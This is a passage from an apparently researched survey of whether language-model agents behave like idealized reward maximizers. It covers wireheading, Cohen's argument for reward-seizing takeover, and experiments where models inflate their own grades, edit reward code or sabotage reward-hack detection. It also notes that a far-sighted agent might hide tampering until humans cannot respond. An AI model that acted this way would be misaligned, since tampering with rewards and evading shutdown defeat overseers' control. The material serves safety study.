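The researchers trained a linear readout to recover the opponent's probabilities from the model's activations, then calculated the best reply to those probabilities. In about 95 per cent of games, that reply had a higher expected payoff than the model's own play. Llama achieved only 34 per cent of the possible improvement over random play, and the calculated replies would have achieved 96 per cent of the rest.

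It is doubtful that the readout found a belief. The researchers had trained it on the opponent's true probabilities, which are close to the frequencies of A and B in the past rounds. A similar predictor that saw only the game's history did nearly as well at this task, so the readout may only have been tracking those frequencies. A more convincing result is that the models also played worse than the best reply to the beliefs they stated, since this comparison doesn't depend on the readout.

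Part of the problem was Llama's bias towards the letter A. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when it was the best reply to the decoded belief, but gave B a much lower probability when B was the best reply. Swapping the order of the options didn't help, because the bias followed the letter. Putting the decoded belief into the prompt reduced the bias but did not reliably raise the payoffs.

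This failure seems to shrink in newer models. For GPT-5.4 mini, a small model from 2026, the gap largely disappeared in games with two actions but reappeared in games with three.

### The belief–action gap in a grid world

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (October 2026), Okcu, Wang and colleagues tested whether reasoning brings a model's actions into line with its beliefs. They had gpt-oss-20b play 200 games on a 9 × 9 grid, in which it made 3,194 decisions. In each game, the model had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal.

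The measure needs a belief and a set of values. Readouts of the activations supply a probability *q*(*s*) for each possible state *s*, meaning the agent's position and whether it has the key and has opened the door. The researchers then infer how much the model values each state from the moves it makes. If *g*(*s*, *a*) is the value of the state that follows action *a*, the belief–action gap for the chosen action *a* is

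$$R=\max_{a'}\sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a')-\sum_s q(s)\,g(s,a)$$

For example, suppose the readout gives a probability of 0.7 that the agent is in a corridor and 0.3 that it is in a room. Moving right leads to a state worth 2 from the corridor and 0 from the room, while moving up leads to a state worth 1 from either. Moving right has an expected value of 1.4 and moving up has an expected value of 1, so an agent that moves up has a gap of 0.4. If the agent could learn its location before choosing, it would move right in the corridor and up in the room, for an expected value of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.7. Perfect information is therefore worth 1.7 − 1.4 = 0.3.

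The researchers compared moves that they forced the model to make immediately with moves it made after reasoning.

| Average per decision | Immediate move | After reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Belief–action gap | 0.467 | 0.268 |
| Value of perfect information | 0.214 | 0.314 |
| Total loss | 0.681 | 0.582 |

The gap fell by 43 per cent, which suggests that reasoning helps a model act on what it believes. But there are several reasons to treat the figure with caution:

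- The prompt showed the whole grid, so an ideal agent would have had no doubt about its position. In states the readout had not seen in training, it named the right cell 35 per cent of the time before reasoning and only 13 per cent after.
- A vaguer belief can shrink the gap by itself. Averaging over many possible positions makes the four moves look more alike, so choosing the wrong one appears to cost less.
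- The inferred values predicted only 29 per cent of held-out moves before reasoning and 45 per cent after, when guessing would get 25 per cent. The researchers fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be in quite the same units.

Their other experiments don't depend on these values. At points during the model's reasoning, the researchers made it choose a move and answer six questions about its current state. Its preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of its answers changed in only 14 of those cases. It switched from a best move to a worse one 161 times, and in 66 of those cases it still answered all six questions correctly. In three games it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it. Mistaken beliefs therefore can't explain most of its changes of move.

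The text of the reasoning had much more influence. When the researchers inserted part of the reasoning from a different decision, the model gave the move from that decision a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move only 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence that endorsed the second-favourite move usually made the model switch, even when it had given its first choice a probability above 0.95. An expected-utility maximiser would change its move only if the sentence gave it new information about the grid or the goal.

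### Choosing which questions to ask

AIXI, the ideal agent, acts well on its present beliefs and also takes actions in order to learn. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, tested the second ability with a version of Battleship. A captain tries to sink hidden ships on an 8 × 8 board, with up to 40 shots and 15 yes-or-no questions. A partner who can see the board answers them, sometimes wrongly.

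If the captain expects the true answer to be yes with probability *p*, and the partner errs with probability *ε*, the expected information from the question is

$$H\big(\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p\big)-H(\varepsilon)$$

where *H*(*p*) is the entropy, in bits, of a yes-or-no event with probability *p*. With *ε* = 0.1, a question that splits the possible boards in half is worth 0.53 bits, a question with *p* = 0.1 is worth 0.21, and a question whose answer the captain already knows is worth nothing.

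Llama-4 Scout wasted 18.5 per cent of its questions, and GPT-4o 14.6 per cent, by asking things whose answers were already certain. GPT-5 and the 42 human players rarely asked such questions. On a 0-to-1 score for accurate shooting, Llama-4 Scout got 0.37, GPT-4o 0.45 and GPT-5 0.72.

The researchers then gave the weaker models a program that generates boards consistent with the answers so far. The model proposed several questions, and the program picked the most informative one, found the tile most likely to contain a ship, and decided whether to ask or shoot. It asked only if the answer would, on average, raise the next shot's chance of a hit enough to justify waiting. With this help, Llama-4 Scout's score rose to 0.76 and GPT-4o's to 0.78. Llama-4 Scout, which had beaten people in 8 per cent of matched games, now beat them in 82 per cent.

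Better questions alone raised the two models' scores by less than 0.03. Most of the benefit came from using the answers properly, which again suggests that the models have trouble turning evidence into action. GPT-5 gained little from the program's questions or shots. Grand and colleagues suggest that it may already use effective strategies, though they didn't test it with the full set of aids because of the cost.

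GPT-5 and the human players asked about eight questions per game, while the weaker models used nearly all of the 15 they were allowed. The scoring did not penalise questions, so an ideal captain would keep asking as long as an answer could improve a shot, and asking fewer questions was not a sign of rationality. The weaker models' mistake was to ask most of their questions at the start, before they had any results to ask about.

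### Gathering evidence and using it

*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) separates two skills that Battleship mixes. In its task, one of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others show red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, without knowing the number in advance, and some buttons are unavailable in each round. The player then names the biased button.

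The choice of button depends on what the agent would learn from each result. All four buttons start with a probability of 0.25. A red result from one of them raises its probability only to 0.375, while a green result lowers it to about 0.06.

The study replaced each player's final answer with the answer Bayesian inference would give from the same presses. Any improvement measures how badly the player used the evidence. The remaining gap to a near-optimal player trained by reinforcement learning measures how badly the player chose what to press.

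Longer reasoning reduced the first kind of loss greatly and the second only modestly. The best model, GPT-5 mini, named the right button about 61 per cent of the time, roughly the human average. Several reasoning models from 2025 used their evidence at least as well as people did, but the top quarter of human players still chose their presses substantially better than any model. One possible reason is that using evidence requires only the results already in the context, while choosing a button requires imagining results that haven't happened and working out what each would imply.

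### Intending to explore

The most recent models in these studies also explore poorly. *LLM Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty in Biochemical Domains* (Akke, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 on simulated laboratory searches. In each of ten rounds, a model chose a few candidates to test, such as protein variants or combinations of reaction conditions, and saw the results. The aim was to find the best candidates in a small number of tests.

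The models mentioned exploration in 92 per cent of their reasoning. Another language model used this reasoning to rate how much each model intended to explore. The ratings did not correlate with how rare the chosen candidates' features were or how different the candidates were from earlier ones, and correlated only weakly with how much new ground the candidates covered. The models mostly chose close relatives of candidates they had already tested, and those that reasoned stayed closer than those that didn't.

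Akke and colleagues conclude that the models try to explore but can't tell which candidates would be informative. They reject the reading that this is another belief–action gap, though it looks like one, because the models largely selected the options they favoured in their reasoning (a correlation of 0.76). Explicitly telling the models to explore changed none of the measures, as we would expect if they already meant to. A statistical tool that estimated each candidate's uncertainty did help.

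The researchers traced the problem to the list of past results in the prompt. When they removed the list, so that a model could learn from the data only through the tool, its choices became about as uncertainty-seeking as those of standard posterior sampling. Some of this exploration may come from the tool, because it also recommends candidates. But the models' stated intentions also predicted their choices better than they had with the list present, which the tool alone would not explain.

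The models also changed their beliefs too much in response to new results, especially in the first round, violating the martingale property. In the strategic games, however, the models' decoded beliefs moved too little by the later rounds. So no single correction, such as telling a model to give new evidence less weight, would make all these agents more Bayesian.

It is less clear how much the poor exploration hurts performance. No set-up beat the best statistical method on average, but the models beat it on two of the seven datasets. Removing the list of results made the models explore more without reliably improving what they found. With only ten rounds, staying close to a good candidate can be a sensible strategy, and Akke and colleagues don't claim that their Bayesian reference is optimal. Their results show that the models fail to explore when they plan to, but not that exploring more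 would have had a higher expected utility.

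## Would such agents take control of their own reward?

An ideal agent that maximises a reward signal over a long future would have good reason to take control of that signal if it could. Language models meet only some of the conditions for this argument. In experiments, trained models have inflated their own grades and occasionally altered the code that computes their reward. These results show that training can produce tampering, but not that a model plans to secure its reward over the long term.

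### Wireheading and other reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. A proxy is unhackable if raising its expected total can never lower the expected total of the true reward.

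Wireheading is a special case in which an agent takes control of the process that measures or delivers its reward. The name comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres compulsively stimulated themselves instead of seeking food.

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model for passing tests. If the model writes a program that works only on the tested inputs, it is reward hacking but not wireheading, because the tests ran correctly but measured the wrong thing. If the model changes the recorded result, it is wireheading, because it has interfered with the measurement. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, stress this distinction because the remedies differ. Better tests would stop the narrow program, but to prevent wireheading, the developer has to keep the model from controlling the measurement.

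The boundary isn't always sharp. In one well-known case, a robot learned to place its gripper between a camera and an object so that it appeared to have grasped the object. Africa and Ting count this as ordinary reward hacking, but the robot also interfered with what the camera could see.

### A box that shows how good the world is

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that an advanced agent would have a reason to wirehead even if its goal were perfectly specified. Cohen explains the argument in an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*.

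In one thought experiment, a magic box displays a number from 0 to 1 that always accurately shows how good the world is. A camera films the display, a program reads the number from the image, and the agent receives it as its reward. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, two hypotheses explain every past reward equally well. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number in the camera's image.

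The agent can test these hypotheses by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the box hypothesis. People can't refute the camera hypothesis by sending a different reward, because that reward also has to reach the agent through the camera. (The agent might consider sources even closer to itself, such as the wire from the camera, but these give it the same reason to interfere.)

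Six assumptions lead from this ambiguity to a disaster:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth having.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the box hypothesis.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control of the signal.
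6. A sufficiently advanced agent can defeat people who try to stop it.

Holding up a piece of paper would give the agent only brief control of its reward, because people would remove the paper or switch the agent off. To maximise reward over a long future, the agent would have to stop them. Even after securing the camera, it would keep acquiring resources, because it would gain by cutting the risk of losing control from one in a million to one in ten million, for which Cohen gives the example of a defence against comets. According to an article about the paper in The Decoder, deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival.

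How much the assumptions about bias and cost matter depends on the agent's time horizon. Suppose the task earns 0.8 per step, control of the camera would earn 1, and running the test means giving up one step's reward. If the agent gives the camera hypothesis a probability of *q* and has *T* steps left, the expected gain from the test is about 0.2*qT*, assuming the agent could then take control immediately without giving up any more reward. It should run the test if *T* is greater than 4/*q*, which is 4,000 steps for *q* = 0.001 and four billion for *q* = one in a billion. With only five steps left, the agent shouldn't run the test unless *q* is above 0.8.

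### Does reward become the agent's goal?

The argument assumes that the agent treats its reward as information about what to pursue. AIXI maximises reward by definition, but in ordinary reinforcement learning a language model doesn't receive its reward as input. The training program uses the reward to adjust the model's parameters, and the resulting model may pursue anything that led to high scores in training.

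*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) makes this objection. Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. For example, if we reward an agent for eating pizza, a reward optimizer would choose the reward without the pizza. Turner argues that training doesn't generally produce such agents. Other critics of the 2022 paper give the example of a monk who knows that a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it because it would change the monk's values.

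Cohen replies that an agent can't collect far more reward than any person could unless it is trying to collect reward. An agent that succeeds at a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each, has to work out what raises the score and then do it. Cohen adds that we can predict the consequences without knowing the agent's deeper reason for pursuing the score. The critics answer that a player can pursue high scores and still refuse to cheat.

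The critics are right that we can't tell from good scores alone whether an agent would cheat. If none of the training games allowed cheating, agents that would cheat given the chance would score as well as those that wouldn't, and training would favour neither. If some games allowed cheating and the cheats went unnoticed, training would favour the agents that cheated. Whether a model learns to cheat therefore depends largely on how often it encounters exploitable graders in training.

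People may be a counterexample to Cohen's view, because evolution selected us for having descendants, yet we use contraception. Cohen thinks the comparison is weak because evolution is slow and can test a change only on real lives. A reinforcement learner with a world model can also practise on imagined situations, including ones where an old habit stops working.

Turner added a note in 2023 saying that the essay concerns model-free policy-gradient training, which adjusts a network directly without planning through a model of the world. So the objection doesn't cover every way of combining a language model with a planner. Whether a search program would take control of its own reward depends mainly on how it scores imagined futures.

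A planner that chooses actions by predicting the reward it will receive, as AIXI does, has a reason to tamper with its grader, since a grader changed to give every answer full marks would give it a high reward. A planner that applies its current grader to the predicted result would see no benefit in that change, because the task would still be undone. Best-of-*n* sampling can select a response that exploits its evaluator's errors, but it doesn't score a response higher for changing the evaluator.

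### Can a language model work out where reward comes from?

Cohen's assumption about forming hypotheses is probably the easiest one for a language model to meet, because pretraining text describes computers, exams and reinforcement learning. Africa and Ting also cite evidence that frontier models are increasingly able to detect when someone is evaluating them.

The assumption about rational planning is more doubtful. In the laboratory searches described earlier, models from early 2026 explored poorly even when they intended to explore. But a pretrained model may not need to experiment to learn that altering the record changes the score. It can learn this from text, much as people know it without having altered an exam result. This makes tampering easier for a language model than for an agent that starts with no knowledge, although it doesn't give the model a reason to tamper.

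### How strongly does pretraining favour the task?

Cohen accepts that the argument fails if the agent is biased strongly enough towards the intended reading. For a chess program, "winning earns reward" is far simpler than a hypothesis that involves a planet, a computer and a simulated board. The difference in simplicity is much smaller for an agent whose work requires it to understand computers and cameras, because the camera hypothesis then adds little complexity.

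Pretraining could bias an agent toward the intended task. Human text contains many requests followed by sincere attempts to fulfil them, so a model trained on it should naturally interpret an instruction as the requester intended. An agent that learns only from reward lacks these examples.

Grading errors could still weaken this bias. Suppose the odds start at a million to one in favour of "do the task" over "get a high score", and each error that rewards a bad answer shifts the odds by a factor of ten towards "get a high score". Six such errors would make the odds even. This is only an analogy, because training doesn't literally update a list of hypotheses about the goal, but it illustrates why many exploitable tasks may overcome a strong initial bias.

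In the box example, developers could try to teach the difference by showing the camera some false numbers and pressing a button to mark them as invalid. But "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button" also fits that evidence. Each exception makes the camera hypothesis more complicated, and Cohen would like researchers to test whether enough exceptions could stop an agent from considering it.

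### Do short episodes prevent wireheading?

Language models usually learn from separate episodes, and each episode's reward depends on what happens during that episode. Cohen agrees that a sufficiently short-sighted agent would not try to take over the world. Experiments would use up too much of the time it cares about, and it would gain nothing from securing rewards after the episode.

One of Cohen's proposals relies on this. The agent and a human operator work in a sealed room, the agent can only display text, and the episode ends before the operator leaves. The agent might still manipulate the operator into giving a high reward, but it would gain nothing by getting the operator to act outside the room later. The design depends on the agent being unable to delay the end of the episode. For example, an agent that maximised reward for "the next hour" might gain from a ninety-minute plan to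 break the clock.

Short episodes are much less effective against small acts of tampering, since changing a recorded score may take only one step. They also give less protection as tasks get longer, because an agent that works on one project for a day can carry out plans that a model answering a single question cannot.

Cohen's argument implies that a far-sighted agent would avoid obvious tampering until it could prevent people from responding, because otherwise they would shut it down. Crude tampering that researchers easily catch is therefore better evidence of short-sighted optimisation or habit than of such an agent.

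Using other AI agents as guards might not help if they also maximise reward. Cohen suggests that a much more advanced agent could offer to secure maximal reward for all of them, and that the guards would have no reason to refuse.

### Reward as a way of teaching

Some critics think AIXI solves the wrong problem. As the commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement pointed out, developers use reward to get the behaviour they want. A system that solved the problem of learning what they want would treat reward as a message about people's wishes, and it would learn nothing about those wishes by altering the message. These critics add that people also learn what others want through their senses, and don't generally conclude that the sensations are the goal.

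Cohen answers that any evidence about a goal has to arrive through something physical. A chatbot might learn its user's wishes from words such as "perfect, that's great". If it came to pursue those words, it could try to control what its microphone picks up. This shows that the wrong interpretation of this evidence is always available, but not that every learner will give it much weight, and human beings are a good reason to think that some won't.

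The commenter also argues that developers drop methods that stop working. This is a reason to think they are less likely to build the agent in Cohen's argument by accident. But developers can drop a method only after they notice it has failed, so this gives little protection against tampering that looks like good performance, or against a first failure too serious to reverse.

### Models that grade their own work

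Africa and Ting prove that wireheading is the best policy when an agent can always give itself the maximum reward of 1 and honest work earns at most *r*, which is less than 1. If future rewards are discounted by a factor *γ* per step, tampering at every step is worth 1/(1 − *γ*). Working honestly for one step and then acting as well as possible is worth at most *r* + *γ*/(1 − *γ*). The difference is

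$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-\left(r+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)=1-r$$

which is positive however short-sighted the agent is. But the result relies on the tampering action being free, always available and perfectly effective. The proof also concerns the best policy, not the one that training will find.

They tested the idea on two small models, Llama-3.1-8B (2024) and Mistral-7B (2023). Each model wrote an answer and then graded it from 0 to 1, with no separate reasoning stage. In one condition, the model's own grade was its reward. In another, the model still graded itself, but its reward came from an outside measure. A third condition dropped the self-grading. Training ran for 500 rounds on classifying film reviews, doing single-digit arithmetic or writing one-sentence news summaries.

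On summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 when it graded itself, while its accuracy was about 0.05. With outside grading and no self-assessment, both were about 0.20. Self-grades exceeded accuracy by about 0.92 when they determined the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't. The difference, about 0.37, better measures how much tying reward to self-grades inflated them. The 0.55 may partly reflect a mismatch of scales. The outside measure, ROUGE, counts overlap with a reference summary, so a decent summary in different words can score low.

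Grade inflation was only about 0.20 on film reviews, where the right answer is clearer. Mistral also kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while inflating its grades, so a model can do the task and exploit the grading at the same time.

The experiment shows that ordinary training quickly finds an easy way to control the reward, but not that either model understood the connection between grades and reward. The reward rose whenever the model wrote a higher grade, so training would have reinforced high grades even in a model with no concept of reward. Accuracy unsurprisingly stagnated, since nothing in that condition rewarded it.

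### Agents that could satisfy their own needs

An experiment with small non-language agents showed that tampering can ruin training even when it isn't the best policy. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) trained agents to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a grid world called DoorKey. In a second task, KeyCorridor, the final step was to pick up a ball.

Besides a reward for finishing, the agents received a reward for satisfying three artificial needs, namely seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need *h* ran from 0 to 1 and started at 0.5. The total drive *D* was the sum of the squares of the needs, and the reward at each step was the fall in *D*. Over an episode of *T* steps, the terms in between cancel:

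$$(D_0-D_1)+(D_1-D_2)+\cdots+(D_{T-1}-D_T)=D_0-D_T\le 0.75$$

An agent could therefore never earn more than 0.75 from its needs, however often it satisfied them. Metoyer then gave some agents an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents with this action solved DoorKey in 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 for agents without it. They solved KeyCorridor in 0 of 20 runs, compared with 20 of 20 without it.

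An ideal planner would have avoided this failure. On 200 sampled DoorKey layouts, Metoyer found that an agent could earn a discounted total reward of at least 1.46 by tampering once or twice and also finishing the task. The trained agents earned about 0.7. Their choices were nearly random, and they used the tampering action on 6 to 27 per cent of steps, compared with 14 per cent for random choice.

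A likely explanation is that the reset removed the guidance the agents needed. Without a reset, picking up the key or opening the door satisfied a need and earned a reward. After a reset, these steps earned almost nothing. Having needs and the reset action made training worse than having no needs. In one comparison, agents rewarded only for finishing solved DoorKey in 11 of 20 runs, while agents with needs and the reset solved it in 1 of 20.

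Charging for each use of the tampering action restored the task:

| Cost per use | Runs that solved DoorKey |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 of 20 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 |

Metoyer had wrongly predicted that agents would keep tampering despite a penalty of 0.1. The result is encouraging for cases where a developer can detect and penalise the action. It also shows that an agent can tamper and stop doing the task without maximising its reward, because these agents received less than half the reward they could have.

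### From small exploits to larger ones

In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues at Anthropic studied whether language models that learn to exploit one grader go on to do worse things. They trained a model of the Claude 2 generation on a series of tasks it could game, beginning with flattering a user's views. They then let it see and edit the code that computed its reward, which it had never done in training. The model, which could reason before acting, altered its reward in 45 of 32,768 attempts, while a model without the earlier training never did so in 100,000. Tampering was rare, but the model had generalized to it from milder exploits without being trained to tamper.

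In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about possible cheats, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training where those cheats worked. Some of the cheats made failing programs register as passes, which is close to wireheading. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in unrelated tests, for instance by cooperating with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time.

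The wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the researchers told the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable, even though it still cheated. This is hard to explain if reward alone determines what a model learns to pursue, because cheating earned the same reward whether or not the prompt allowed it. The result fits Turner's view better, since the context of the rewarded behaviour affected what the model learned from it. But it is little reassurance about safety, because a model can become harmful without making reward its goal. The researchers had also given the model information about the cheats, so the experiment doesn't show how often a model would find them unaided.

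### Telling a habit from a plan

A model may exploit a grader because it learned a habit that used to earn reward, or because it predicts that the exploit will earn reward now. The essay *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between the target states an agent tries to bring about and the success metric used to train it. Once the agent stops learning, it still pursues its target states, but the metric no longer changes them.

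Turner's pizza test would separate the two if a model understood the choice and believed it was real. Researchers could also change the situation and see how the model responds:

| Change | A habit predicts | Planning for reward predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The model learns that an old exploit no longer pays | It often continues | It stops without retraining |
| An unfamiliar way to control the score appears | It uses it only if it resembles the old exploit | It uses it if the expected reward is higher |
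| Tampering costs reward now but brings more later | It rarely tampers | It tampers if the total is worth it |
| The model learns that nobody will score the task | It often continues | It has no reward-based reason to continue |

None of these tests is decisive alone. A model whose goal is to get a user's approval, or to make a test display "pass", may pursue that result flexibly without having the training reward as a goal. To distinguish these goals, researchers would need to test the model where it can get approval without reward, and where it can get reward without approval. The model might also behave differently if its input suggests that it is being tested.

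The experiments so far don't separate habits from plans very well. Africa and Ting rewarded the exact behaviour they later measured. Metoyer's agents didn't tamper when the penalty for it was high, but Metoyer trained new agents for each penalty, so the result doesn't show that an agent would recalculate if the penalty changed. Denison and colleagues come closest to separating the two, because their model tampered in a way it had not practised, but a general habit of gaming tasks could also explain that result.

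### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) offers a remedy based on AIXI. The agent normally receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large negative reward, −*L*. After a long run of good rewards, it could lose far more than it could gain by trying something new. If its expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, chooses the next action.

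Let *p* be the probability that every reward from now on will be −*L*. Since the agent can otherwise expect at most 1, its value *V* satisfies

$$V \le (1-p)\times 1 + p\times(-L)=1-(L+1)p$$

With *L* = 999, the mentor takes over whenever *p* is at least 0.002. Ordinary bad luck can't make the mentor take over, because ordinary rewards never fall below 0.

A Solomonoff-style prior gives the agent a reason to avoid unprecedented events. For any simple event that has not yet happened, a fairly short program describes a world that behaves normally until the event and then gives a reward of −*L* forever. Past data can't rule that program out. The case against relying on a KL penalty used the same construction, but Ebtekar and Cohen use it as a safeguard.

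They prove that, if *L* is large enough, the reward-maximising part of the agent will never cause a given simple event unless a mentor has caused it first. So if a short program could recognise wireheading from the agent's record of actions, observations and rewards, and no mentor ever did it, the agent would not do it either.

The agent also learns from its mentors by handing them control for a while at random times. The chance of starting a handover at step *t* is *t*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which falls to 1 per cent by step one million. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

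But strengthening the safety guarantee by raising *L* weakens the performance guarantee. To cover an event that takes *K* bits to recognise, *L* must be at least 2<sup>*K*+*C*</sup>, where *C* is an unknown constant. Even without the constant, an event that takes 30 bits requires an *L* of about a billion. The bound on the agent's total squared shortfall after *T* steps includes the term 6(*L* + 1)²*T*<sup>2/3</sup>. No single step can add more than 1 to the total, so the bound is uninformative until *T* exceeds 216(*L* + 1)<sup>6</sup>. For *L* = 999, that is more than 10<sup>20</sup> steps. The agent might learn much faster in practice than the proof guarantees.

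Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge several other limits. Nobody can compute the agent exactly. It avoids new things whether they are good or bad, so it may refuse to do something that its mentors could not. The mentors must themselves be safe, even when they take over partway through something the agent started. The agent might also build a successor without the handcuffs, and a mentor who then took control of the original might be unable to stop the successor.

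Ebtekar and Cohen hope that developers could adapt the method to neural networks if the networks approximate Solomonoff induction well enough. But the safeguard works only if the agent assigns enough probability to disasters it has never seen, and Li and Teng's results offer little assurance that a network will predict rare events accurately.

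## Would such agents deceive their own senses, or hold beliefs that evidence cannot correct?

An ideal agent may feed itself false observations, keep a false belief because it never tests it, or plan as if nothing in the world could alter it. Only some of the assumptions behind these failures hold for language-model agents. The evidence that they would choose false observations is weak, but training can make them stop trying actions that would have worked. They have a lot of information about machines like themselves, yet they often predict their own behaviour no better than they predict the behaviour of AI assistants in general.

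### The delusion box

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) describes an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between an agent and the rest of the world. The box applies a function to each observation, and the agent receives the result. At first the function changes nothing, but the agent can rewrite it at any time. The box stands for anything that gives an agent control over its own inputs, such as access to the software that runs its camera. Unlike self-delusion, in which a predictor mistakenly treats its own actions as evidence, using the box need not be an error, because the agent may know that the observations are false.

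Ring and Orseau ask whether four agents would use it. All four plan as AIXI does, but they value different things.

| Agent | What it values | Does it use the box? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reinforcement learner | The reward it receives | Yes, to set every reward to the maximum |
| Goal seeker | Observations that show its goal achieved | Yes, to produce those observations sooner |
| Prediction seeker | Guessing its next observation correctly | Yes, to make its observations predictable |
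| Knowledge seeker | Ruling out hypotheses about its world | Not constantly, because it learns little from observations it wrote itself |

The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. Let *p* be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and *r* the average reward it expects if the box exists but goes unused. Rewards run from 0 to 1. Trying the box is worth at least *p*. Leaving it alone is worth at most *pr* + (1 − *p*), even if the agent would get full reward without a box. The agent will therefore use the box once *p* exceeds 1/(2 − *r*), which is 83 per cent for *r* = 0.8.

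The goal seeker can prefer faking its goal at a much lower *p*. The goal loses half its value with each step of delay, so if it takes 20 steps to achieve and 10 to fake, the agent prefers to fake it once *p* exceeds 2<sup>−10</sup>, or about one in a thousand.

The reinforcement learner has to falsify only its reward, so it can still see the world and plan. The goal seeker and the prediction seeker have to replace their other observations, so they can no longer see the world. Ring and Orseau argue informally for most of this, and their argument about the knowledge seeker covers only a version that already knows its environment. The knowledge seeker would make a poor assistant because its goal is not to finish tasks.

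### Valuing the world instead of the observations

In *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), Hibbard proposes that an agent should learn a model of its environment and value the states in that model. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) illustrates this with Hibbard's own dogs. Hibbard wants the dogs to be well and judges whether they are by a mental picture that depends on accurate observations, so false observations would make this harder to judge.

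Suppose an agent can either put out food, which leaves the dogs fed with probability 0.95, or play itself a video of fed dogs. An agent that values the sight of fed dogs prefers the video, which is worth 1, but an agent that values the dogs' condition prefers to put out food, because the video leaves them hungry and is worth 0. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise concludes from a formal analysis that an agent whose utility depends only on the underlying state has no incentive to delude itself, while a utility function that counts received reward strongly favours delusion. An agent that has to learn what to value may still gain by steering the evidence towards values that are easier to satisfy.

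This remedy depends on the agent having an accurate model. Hibbard answers in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that an agent with a bad model would have simpler problems, such as trying to dry its hair with a pistol. But a model can be accurate in ordinary situations and still be wrong about tampering. The taxi networks, similarly, gave excellent directions until someone forced a detour.

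*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small version of the problem. An agent waters tomato plants by walking over them, and each plant has a 3 per cent chance of drying out at every step. The agent's reward is the number of plants that look watered. If it steps onto a square with a bucket, the bucket covers its head and every plant looks watered. From reward alone, the agent can't tell whether it has blinded itself or found a sprinkler that waters every plant.

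One answer, which Leike and colleagues credit to Everitt and others, is to let the agent learn how good a state is from information it receives elsewhere, such as human preferences or stories. With several sources, it can detect that one has become corrupted. Training text gives language models this kind of information from the start, for example that putting a bucket on your head doesn't water plants.

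### Which of these agents does a language model resemble?

A base model is a predictor, but it resembles the prediction seeker least of all. Pretraining rewards it for predicting text it can't influence, so it never learns to choose actions that would make later text easier to predict.

Training with reinforcement learning makes a model more like the reinforcement learner, but the model doesn't normally see its reward, so it can't simply replace that part of its input. An agent that works from instructions may be more like the goal seeker. If training has taught it to value a display that reads "all tests passed", it has a reason to fake the display, but if it values working software, it resembles Hibbard's agent. The instruction doesn't determine which of the two the model has learned to value.

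*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on a text version of the tomato task, without training them on it.

| Model | Reward for plants that looked watered | Reward for plants that were watered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B, without extended reasoning | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, with extended reasoning | 7.8 | 3.8 |
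| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

Çağatan and Zhao interpret the gaps as signs that models exploited their observations. But the prompt contained only the grid, the agent's symbol and the available moves. It did not explain the task or the bucket, so a model could have stepped onto the bucket square without knowing its effect. An agent that had discovered this effect and cared about apparent reward would have stayed there and earned about 55. A better test would explain the bucket and the purpose of the task, then check whether the model still used the bucket.

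### A belief that the agent never tests

An agent can also go wrong when its observations are accurate. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows how to make AIXI follow almost any routine by changing its prior.

Take any computable routine. Now imagine a trap world that behaves exactly as an ordinary universal mixture predicts while the agent follows the routine, but pays zero reward forever after the first deviation. If *ν* is the trap world and *ξ* is the ordinary mixture, the new prior is

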